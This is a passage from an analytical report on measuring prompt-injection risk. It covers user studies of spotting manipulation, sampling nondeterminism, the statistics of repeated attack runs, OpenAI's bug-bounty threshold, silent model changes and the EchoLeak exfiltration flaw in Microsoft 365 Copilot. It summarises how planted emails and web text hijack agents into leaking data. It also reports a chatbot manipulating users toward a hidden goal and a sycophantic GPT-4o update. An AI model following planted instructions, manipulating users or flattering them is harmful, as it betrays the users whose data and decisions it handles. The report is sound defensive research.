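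Telling people about manipulation can change what they believe as well as what they notice. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. The interface showed some of them explanations of the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. These people's beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than the beliefs of people who saw no explanations. Comparing beliefs before and after the conversation comes closer to measuring harm than asking whether anything seemed odd, although a changed belief needn't lead to a bad decision.

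Smith and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people may recognise manipulation without changing their behaviour, and may even feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. In interviews for an early version of the interface, participants rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic and paid more attention to short labels attached to the messages. Li and colleagues similarly found that warnings help most when they are easy to act on. Like the alerts, the explanations are limited because a real product would first have to detect the manipulation.

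### Approving an action

Many agents ask the user for permission before a risky step, such as sending an email or running a command. The developer can count how often users approve, but this rate does not directly measure their caution, because almost all the requests in normal use are harmless.

Suppose an email assistant makes 1,000 requests for permission, and ten of them come from planted text. Three invented users respond differently:

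| User | Requests approved | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Rejects only the harmful requests | 99% | None |
| Rejects 7% at random | 93% | About 9 of 10 |

The third user has the lowest approval rate but is hardly protected, while the second is perfectly protected. An approval rate of 93% or 99% is therefore weak evidence of whether permission requests stop attacks. To test that, we need the approval rate among harmful requests, and calculating it requires knowing which requests were harmful. A developer could search its logs for them, but it would miss any it didn't recognise. It could also send fake harmful requests to users who had agreed to occasional tests.

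The interactive alert in *Are You Sure?* resembles a permission request, because participants had to respond before they could continue. They still reported nothing unusual in 75% of tasks. Unlike granting permission, though, acknowledging an alert doesn't authorise an action, and a person who would dismiss a general warning might hesitate over a request to send an invoice to a stranger. About half of the participants (51.8%) said that assistants should ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, but this doesn't show that they would read the requests carefully.

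The differences between tasks in that study suggest that the content of a permission request matters. If the assistant only asks whether it may send an email, the user has to open the draft to check it, but a user who is shown an unfamiliar address and the name of the attached file can see the problem at a glance. Even a detailed request wouldn't help with an attack that changes a summary, because the assistant doesn't need permission to write one.

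### What research on persuasion leaves open

Experiments on AI persuasion involve far more people than any of these studies, though their results may not apply to prompt injection. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found that AI systems changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. People also seemed largely unable to tell when a claim was false. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly the listener felt the speaker had lied or made things up.

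This is a reason to doubt that users would recognise a false statement in an injected answer from the wording alone. It doesn't show how many would believe it or act on it. The AI systems in these experiments had only one task, to persuade someone, and a median of 14 minutes to do it. They relied on quantity, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to a human debater's message length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. An injection that changes one sentence in a page summary doesn't present nearly as many claims.

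On the other hand, that sentence may not need to persuade anyone, because a person who asks for a summary of a page has no particular opinion to defend and may accept what the assistant writes. But they may also have the original page open and could check it. None of the experiments measured the net effect of these differences, and the participants were volunteers in online surveys who had chosen to have the conversations.

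The AI's effect on opinions also faded among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading matters for a political campaign, but a user who transfers money on a false instruction loses it at once, even if they later stop believing the instruction.

### Testing people who don't know they are being tested

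The ideal experiment would attack ordinary people while they used a real product for their own purposes, but this would be unethical because they would not have consented and could lose money or private data. Explaining the experiment fully and asking for consent solves that problem but biases the result, because people who know that an assistant's answers may be deceptive will examine them more closely than usual.

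Researchers usually compromise by telling participants part of the truth. Zhan and colleagues told people that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot, revealed its full purpose at the end and let them withdraw their data. They also ran the models on the university's own computers so that no outside company received participants' personal details. Li and colleagues obtained consent without mentioning the attacks, told everyone about them afterwards and used simulated inboxes and documents. Ethics boards approved both studies.

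The simulated work tasks have another advantage over real accounts, because the researchers know exactly what the assistant did and what the correct answer was. All the participants in *Are You Sure?* rated the tasks as at least moderately realistic, but they lacked the knowledge and motives people have when using their own accounts. People know their own inboxes and would probably wonder why an assistant had written to a stranger, whereas every name in a simulated inbox is new to the participant. Participants also have no money at stake and earn the same fee whether or not the assistant leaks someone's data.

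Those differences would make participants less likely to notice an attack than real users, but others would make them more likely to. People in a study may suspect a trick. The team also excluded 26 of the original 329 participants, including nine who finished in under 20 minutes, and hurried users, who are common on real products, are presumably among the easiest to deceive. Participants also met an attack in every task, whereas someone who has used an assistant for months without an incident has less reason to be watchful. Since these biases point in opposite directions, it is unclear whether the noticing rate for a real product would be above or below 8.6%.

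Simulated tasks are still a reasonable way to compare warnings or interfaces, because most of the biases affect all groups alike. If people in a simulation notice attacks more often when the assistant lists its actions, they will probably do so at work too, even if the rates themselves differ. Simulations are much less suitable for estimating how many customers a successful attack would deceive.

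Researchers could improve the simulations without taking more ethical risks. They could mix compromised tasks with clean ones, which would supply the missing control and make attacks less frequent. They could save every question about manipulation until after the last task. They could also pay a bonus that shrinks when a participant hires the wrong candidate or leaks a file, so that people have something to lose and the researchers can record losses as well as impressions. Such a study would need about 770 compromised tasks and 770 clean ones to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a noticing rate of 8.6% from a false alarm rate of 5%, and more if the same person's answers tend to be alike.

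Li and colleagues also propose following people inside organisations for weeks or months. Employees could agree in advance to a few harmless test attacks at unannounced times, provided that no real data would leave the company. They would know that a test might come, but few people stay alert for months. The study would measure how often employees notice attacks and how often they approve them in their own inboxes, where they recognise colleagues' names and care about the work. It would need the employer's cooperation, and probably the developer's too, since someone has to make sure that a test attack on a live product can't do real damage.

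## Why the same attack succeeds on one run and fails on the next

People respond differently to a compromised assistant, but the assistant's own behaviour varies too. With the same page, request and product version, the recipe assistant may add honey to one visitor's list and leave it off another's. A researcher who tries the attack once, or even five times, can easily reach the wrong conclusion about it.

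### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Software called a decoder converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, and the model then computes new scores for the text with that token added. A decoder that samples picks at random, so a token with a probability of 20% comes up in about a fifth of draws. The probability of token i is

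p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score, the sum covers the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate the probabilities for an invented customer-support agent with only four possible next steps, each treated as a single token:

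| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, this agent looks up the order in about 64 of 100 runs and does something else in the rest. A different token may only change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change which tool call an agent makes, which changes the result the agent reads next and what it does afterwards.

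Whether an injection succeeds can depend on a single sampled token. If planted text raises the probability of the token that starts an unwanted tool call to 20%, the model begins that call on about one run in five. Some decoders discard unlikely tokens before sampling, so an attack that depends on a token with a 1% probability might never work.

### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

At a temperature of zero, the decoder always picks the most probable token. Researchers sometimes use this setting to make their tests repeatable, but it can change the success rate. The decoder would never pick a harmful token with a probability of 20% if another token were more probable, but it would always pick one with a probability of 60%. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report that one model solved 31.4% of programming tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4%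 at zero, in the same harness. A test at temperature zero may therefore give a poor estimate of how often an attack works on a product that runs at a higher temperature.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical output either. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described an experiment in which the company asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

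The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch to save time. The batch size affects how the software groups its additions, so the number of other people using the server can slightly change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If the top two tokens are almost tied, this can swap their order, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

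The same batch of requests produces the same answers, but a user can't control what else is in the batch, so the same attack can get different answers on different runs. People often attribute this variation to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time.

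The company then rewrote the operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS built on this work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a program for running language models (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that identical output is a solvable engineering problem and describes another system, LLM-42, which checks and if necessary redoes the output only for requests that need to be repeatable. But outsiders can't switch on such a mode in a commercial product, and its developer has little reason to accept the slowdown if customers don't mind slightly different answers.

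Estimates of the server's effect vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on the same tasks at temperature zero changed by double-digit percentages between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found smaller differences when they ran each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation was no smaller at temperature zero.

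Server effects also occur in products that sample tokens at random. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities shifted between runs on four small models. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. An attack that the model is almost certain to follow or ignore should therefore give fairly stable results. For an attack in the middle of the range, the random draw probably matters more than the server. If a busy server raised the probability of the harmful token from 50% to 52%, the attack would succeed in only about two more runs per 100.

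Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that sampling makes a single test less reliable. He tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests, comparing single responses with a verdict based on many. The single response and the verdict agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. He sent direct requests to a small model without tools, and an agent has more steps at which runs can diverge.

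### When the input only looks the same

The model may receive different text even when a tester types the same request twice. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an agent's input also includes the conversation so far, stored memories, retrieved documents, available tools and the results those tools return. On a second visit, the recipe assistant's stored memories might include the user's dislike of sweet food. A search might return a different recipe first, or a shopping tool might time out and need to be called again. Fixing the decoder's random numbers would not prevent these differences.

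Where the planted text appears may also matter. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) calculates a separate success rate for each position of the planted text in a sequence of tool results. In a live product, the position can change without the tester noticing, for example if the assistant runs an extra search before opening the page.

Researchers can remove some of these differences by starting every run from the same state. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) ran each injection 50 times, each time in a fresh software container, so that nothing carried over between runs. Researchers can also record the complete request sent to the model. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) repeated an attack three times on Jev, a system that assigns probabilities to a set of possible actions. The requests were identical in all 510 cases, and Jev chose the attacker's action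 equally often in 506 of them. The differences in the other four can't have come from changes in the input.

Ordinary variation can also make an attack look more harmful than it is. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) compared 9,449 pairs of runs in a simulated web environment. Both runs in a pair used the same agent, task and random seed, but only one included an attack. In 29.1% of pairs, the agent did the task well without the attack and badly with it, and in 5.5% the reverse happened. The attack is unlikely to have helped the agent, so the 5.5% reflects chance, which must also account for some of the 29.1%. Subtracting 5.5% from 29.1% gives the overall fall in good results of 23.6 percentage points, from 78.0% to 54.4%.

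### What repetition can establish

In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, Selvi (2024), a security tester at NCC Group, shows an injection that failed on one attempt and worked when he sent the same text again. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into a database query. A database responds to the same query in the same way, so a tester can draw a definite conclusion from one failed attempt. But if a prompt injection succeeds 10% of the time, a tester who stops after five attempts has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing it.

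A confidence interval expresses how much a number of runs can reveal. For five successes in ten runs, the 95% interval is about 19% to 81%. If the true rate were 19%, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of five or more successes, and if it were 81%, about a 2.5% chance of five or fewer. The interval narrows slowly as the number of runs grows:

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
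| 5 successes in 10 runs | 19% to 81% |
| 25 in 50 | 36% to 64% |
| 50 in 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 500 in 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

If an attack fails on all n runs, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound comes from setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the true rate p. The bound is about 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. The approximation overstates the bound for short tests, giving 30% after ten failures when the exact figure is 26%.

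Like the at-least-once formula, these calculations assume independent runs and a fixed success rate. Runs in the same account may not be independent, because they can influence one another through the assistant's memory.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues warn in their study of jailbreak benchmarks that picking the best of many responses can amplify false successes. A judge that wrongly reports a success in 2% of failed attempts has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 of them. Selvi describes how a human tester can make the same mistake by believing that a model's invented list of secret instructions is real.

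A few repeats give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested six combinations of model and condition three times each, using attackers that manipulate an agent through conversation. The standard deviation of the success rate averaged 7.1 percentage points and ranged from 0 to 11.5. The published figures are consistent with ten tasks in one condition and six in the other, so a change in a single task would move the rate by 10 or 17 points. GPT-5.4's standard deviation of zero in one condition means only that its three runs happened to have the same total. The full test uses 320 tasks per model, which makes its overall rates much steadier.

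### More runs or more tasks

Running one attack 1,000 times gives a precise success rate for that attack on that task. It reveals almost nothing about other tasks. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on half of an assistant's tasks and 55% of the time on the other half, an average of 30%. A researcher picks m tasks at random, runs the attack n times on each and takes the average. The standard error, which is the typical distance between this estimate and the true average, is

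√(V/m + W/(m × n))

V is the variance of the success rate between tasks, here 0.0625. W is the average variance of a single run within a task, here 0.1475. More runs shrink only the second term:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 18 points |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 18 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5 points |

With 100 runs, testing 100 tasks once each is about four times as accurate as testing two tasks 50 times each. Adding 1,900 runs on the same two tasks hardly improves the accuracy. A researcher who mistook the 100 runs on two tasks for runs on 100 different tasks would report a standard error of about 5 percentage points instead of 18.

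*I Think, Therefore I Attack* made 1,200 runs on only two tasks, so it can compare versions of an attack on those tasks quite well but can't give a general success rate for agents. *Divide and Inject* (2026) states this limit for its own results. It repeated two automated searches for attacks three times each on the same 81 combinations of task and attacker goal. The standard deviations, between 0.7 and 5.8 percentage points, measure variation in the searches "rather than generalization to new tasks".

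The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena shows that an attack's success depends on the task. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families, which they therefore call universal, but these strategies transferred across only 21 of the 41 scenarios.

A single run per task still gives little information about any particular task. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that one of their programming agents would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so five attempts would give mixed results on about 37% of tasks. If attacks vary similarly, anyone who wants to find and fix the weak tasks has to test every task repeatedly.

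### OpenAI's 50% rule

A bug report concerns a single attack, so repeated runs are the right evidence for it. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March that covers planted text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. The behaviour must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible issue, and OpenAI decides the amount.

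OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many runs a researcher needs. The number makes a great difference for attacks near the threshold:

| True success rate | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 runs | Chance of at least 50 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

With ten runs, an attack that falls short of the requirement at 40% still passes the test more than a third of the time, and one that meets it comfortably at 60% fails the test one time in six. A researcher with a 40% attack could also run three batches of ten and submit the best one, which would raise the chance of passing to 75%. With 100 runs, the test separates 40% from 60% quite well, but an attack at exactly 50% still passes only slightly more than half the time.

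Test conditions also matter. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that any account used as a victim must be a test account the researcher owns. This protects customers, but a test account may have a nearly empty inbox and no stored memories. The same attack could work more or less often on someone who has used the product for a year.

The rule is also a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. An attack that works 5% of the time would fail OpenAI's test almost every time, but if 1,000 agents read the page that contains it, it can be expected to succeed about 50 times. Putting text on a page takes the attacker the same effort however many agents read it. Even an attacker with a single target may be able to send 20 emails, which would give a 64% chance of at least one success if each had an independent 5% chance of working.

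OpenAI may still reward less reliable attacks. Its announcement lists other harmful agent actions separately, without repeating the 50% requirement. OpenAI also says it may reward further flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. The announcement doesn't specify whether a severe injection that works 5% of the time could qualify this way.

### The case for a threshold

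The people who receive these reports have to confirm the flaw before anyone can fix it. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes the difficulty of doing so. Google began offering rewards for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023 and received over 140 reports in the first year. About one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate in its wider bug programme.

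Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models can respond differently to the same text, and a model's tuning can differ between contexts or change over time. When an attempt failed, staff couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the behaviour happened "about once every hundred times" and they should keep trying.

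To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once, staff need five attempts if its success rate is 50%, 59 if it is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. At 299 attempts each, 140 reports would take about 42,000 runs, and many of those might test reports that were wrong. Staff may also have to inspect each run by hand, and checking a repair takes about as many attempts again. A threshold of 50% keeps this work manageable and moves much of the testing to the researcher, who knows the attack best.

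This is a good argument for limiting which reports a company pays for, as long as nobody treats the remaining attacks as harmless. The threshold can also exclude flaws that developers have only partly fixed. If a change reduced an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, a new report of the same flaw would probably no longer qualify.

A company could instead vary the requirement with the severity of the harm and ask for more runs when the success rate is low. Five successes in 100 fresh runs give a 95% interval of about 2% to 11% for the success rate. If the researcher includes the records of those five runs, staff can check that the successes were genuine before trying to reproduce the attack, and will know to expect dozens of attempts rather than five. Google said it would look for ways to collect the technical details needed to reproduce a report while protecting users' privacy, which would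 help most with attacks that rarely succeed.

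## Why results cannot be checked after a product changes

Repeating a test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but only while the product stays the same. Suppose again that one team tests the recipe page and finds honey on 300 of 1,000 lists, and a second team repeats the test six months later and finds it on 100 of 1,000. Chance can't explain so large a drop, so the test conditions must have changed. The product may have changed without the developer announcing it.

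### What changes under a fixed name

| What changes | Possible effect on the recipe attack |
|---|---|
| Model | A retrained model follows planted text less often |
| Developer instructions | A new sentence tells the assistant to list only the recipe's ingredients |
| Filters | A new filter removes the planted text |
| Tools | The shopping tool starts asking for confirmation |
| Retrieval index | The assistant's search no longer finds the page |
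| Interface | The product starts showing changes to the basket |
| Staged rollout | Two visitors get different versions on the same day |

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, contrast hosted AI products with ordinary software. A CVE record, the public entry for a known security flaw, lists the affected versions of a program. Those versions don't change, so a tester who can still obtain one can rerun the attack. The name of a hosted AI product only directs a request to whatever the provider is running at that moment. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name stable if it leads to the same configuration throughout a stated context, such as a period, a region or a group of users. Without that stability, nobody can later tell which system a published finding describes, even if the finding is true.

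In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. Providers can also change a model's behavior by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's servers that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

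OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to some answers, which could in principle show when the configuration has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of these codes for six model names over two months. No name was stable enough to identify a single configuration, not even the dated versions that customers choose because they expect them not to change.

### What a failed reproduction means

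A second team that gets a lower success rate has several explanations to choose from, and the rate alone won't decide between them:

| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | More runs of the same attack | The rate returns to about 30% |
| A patch aimed at the published text | Unpublished wordings with the same goal | The published text fails but the others still work |
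| A general fix | The same unpublished wordings, then attacks revised for the new version | All of them work much less often than before |
| A different configuration | The same attack from other accounts, regions and settings | The rate differs between them on the same day |
| A fault in the second team's set-up | The same attack on a downloaded model that both teams can run | The unchanged model also gives a lower rate |

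Small tests often can't rule out chance as the reason two results differ. Suppose the first team had three successes in ten runs and the second had none in ten. If the three successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, all three would be in the first team's ten about 11% of the time.

The first team has to prepare before the product changes if it wants to distinguish a narrow patch from a general fix. It could test 20 wordings, publish ten and keep ten back. Both halves might work 30% of the time at first. If the published half later works 2% of the time and the unpublished half 28%, the developer has probably blocked the published texts. If both halves have fallen to 2%, the fix covers more than the published examples. The developer may still have found the unpublished wordings in its logs, so testing some newly written attacks is a useful check.

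A team that has only the published text can't make this comparison. It can write its own variants, but if those fail, it doesn't know whether they would ever have worked.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on eight kinds of task. The researchers sent the same questions to both versions of each model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), with the default system prompt and a low temperature of 0.1.

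| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak, answered | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Code that ran as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code that ran after removing extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

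The last two rows support the main objection to the study, that part of the measured decline was a change in format. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, so the raw output failed when the researchers submitted it to an automatic judge. With the marks removed, the code was better than in March. Chen and colleagues report both figures and reply that the format matters too, because a program that feeds the model's output directly into other software would have stopped working.

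The prime number result has a similar weakness. In June, GPT-4 called nearly every number composite. Half of the 1,000 test numbers were prime, so it scored about 50%. According to the paper's error breakdown, it was right about more than 99% of the composite numbers and about 2% of the primes. The June version would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only composite numbers. Its behaviour had changed, but how far its score fell depended on the mix of primes and composites in the test.

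The jailbreak row is the most relevant to attack research. With 100 questions, a fall from 78% to 31% is far too large to be chance, and anyone who tried to reproduce the March figure in June would have failed. The cause is harder to establish. The study used a single jailbreak, the one with the most votes on a public website, so OpenAI may have trained the model against that specific text. GPT-4 also answered fewer of the plain questions, which suggests that it had become more cautious overall. Testing several other jailbreaks on both versions would have helped to separate these two explanations.

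The study also measured how much answers varied between runs of the same version. On an opinion survey, two runs of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers changed between the two versions. The study is limited as evidence of silent change mainly because it compared two versions with different dates, which customers could tell apart.

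In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in long conversations with OpenAI's models, and graded how far the answers encouraged the user. When they tested ChatGPT-5 again two months later under the same API name, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. They used only 14 opening scenarios, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

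### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

A tester who suspects a change can compare the service's answers with a reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends 20 to 25 prompts to both the reference and the service and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers from the same set. The test measures the difference:

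average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 20 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sets match at only 15. Adding the two within-set averages and subtracting twice the between-set average gives 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the figure to see whether chance could produce a 10. If almost no shuffle reaches 10, the service is probably running something else.

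In simulations with the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as watermarking and quantization (storing the model's parameters with less precision to save money). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the parameters Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test.

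A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), reports that the method detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. The paper also found that running the same model on different software could produce a false alarm.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another test, which compares each answer from the service with many answers, typically 100, from a local copy of the model. The test missed mild quantization in two of three models, as did the two other methods compared with it. But it was the best of the three methods at detecting a hidden jailbreaking instruction that a provider had added to users' requests. Detecting added instructions matters more for prompt injection than detecting quantization, because different developer instructions can greatly change an attack's success rate.

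Frequent monitoring used to be expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) cut the cost by sending a single letter, "x", and asking for a single token in reply. They also request the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several possible tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the test compares their averages over time. Only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return log probabilities.

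Chauvin and colleagues removed this requirement in their 2026 paper. They search for very short inputs for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable reply. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model usually breaks the tie, so only one of the tokens appears.

The table gives the cost of hourly checks for a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The score, known as AUC, is the probability that a changed model looks more suspicious to the test than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

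| Method | What the service must return | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log probabilities | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied tokens | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first three scores come from the 2025 paper and the last from the 2026 paper. The 2026 paper used more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences between its score and the other three mean little. In the 2026 paper, a version of the equality test run at temperature zero scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

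Both cheap methods flagged suspected changes in commercial services. The log probability method flagged 37 in 189 services over more than four months, or 0.86 per service per year. Thirty-four of these affected models with public parameters, which users might have expected to be the most stable. The newer method flagged eight of 53 services in 23 days, while the earlier rate would predict about three. It may be more sensitive, or the cheap services it monitored may change more often. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one of the eight, a switch to a different model. The team asked four providers about suspected changes in the earlier study, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so most of these findings remain unconfirmed.

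A new fingerprint is weak evidence that an attack's success rate has changed, because a provider can change its servers without much effect on the answers. This could explain why the earlier study flagged no changes in 19 OpenAI services, while Ristea and Mavroudis found unstable fingerprints. The earlier study also set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so it may have missed smaller changes.

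Continuous monitoring produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly report about 18 changes a year in a service that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this problem by accumulating evidence from a fixed set of prompts, using a statistic that stays valid however often the tester checks the results.

### From a changed model to a changed success rate

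None of these methods measures prompt injection. A new filter against planted text would probably not change the reply to the letter "x", while a harmless server update might set off an alarm. An alarm is a good reason to rerun an attack test, but the lack of one is poor evidence that the old success rate still holds.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures changes in behaviour directly, using three checks borrowed from laboratory science. The first compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how much apparent change is noise. The second changes the model by known amounts to find out what the test can detect. The third, used when the test detects nothing, estimates how large a change it could have missed. If an injection test had 60 successes in 200 runs on both dates, the third check would give a 95% interval for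 the change in success rate of about nine percentage points in either direction, so "no change" would be too strong a conclusion.

Kaplan's results also show why a retest should use the same reasoning setting as the original test. He trained a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share rose. The study covered one small model and a different kind of failure from prompt injection, but a provider that shortens a model's reasoning to save money could alter an attack's success rate without changing the model itself.

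### EchoLeak, from discovery to patch

EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is among the best-documented prompt injections in a commercial product. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker only had to send an email, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. When Copilot later read the email while working for the recipient, the planted text made it collect other data from the organisation and put it into an outgoing request that the attacker could see.

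Microsoft fixed the flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both describe a flaw that leaks information over a network without any action by the user.

An outsider can now check only some of what is known about the case:

| Claim | What an outsider can check today |
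|---|---|
| The flaw existed | The discoverer's and Microsoft's accounts, but not the old service |
| It was severe | The two scores and the reasons for them |
| Microsoft fixed it | Whether similar emails fail against a test account now |
| Nobody exploited it | Nothing, because the evidence is in Microsoft's logs |
| The attack worked at a certain rate | Nothing, because the old version is no longer available to test |

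Microsoft's confirmation of Aim Security's report is strong evidence that the flaw was real, since Microsoft had little reason to confirm a false report. The evidence about the repair is weaker. If a similar email fails today, Microsoft may have blocked the route the data left by, made Copilot less likely to follow instructions in emails, or replaced the model for unrelated reasons.

An earlier flaw in the same product suggests that this distinction matters. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack, found in February 2024, in which a planted email made Copilot gather private data and hide it in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed it that July. The later EchoLeak attack also used a planted email to make Copilot collect private data, but needed no click. Either the first fix blocked only one way of sending data out, or later changes to the product opened another.

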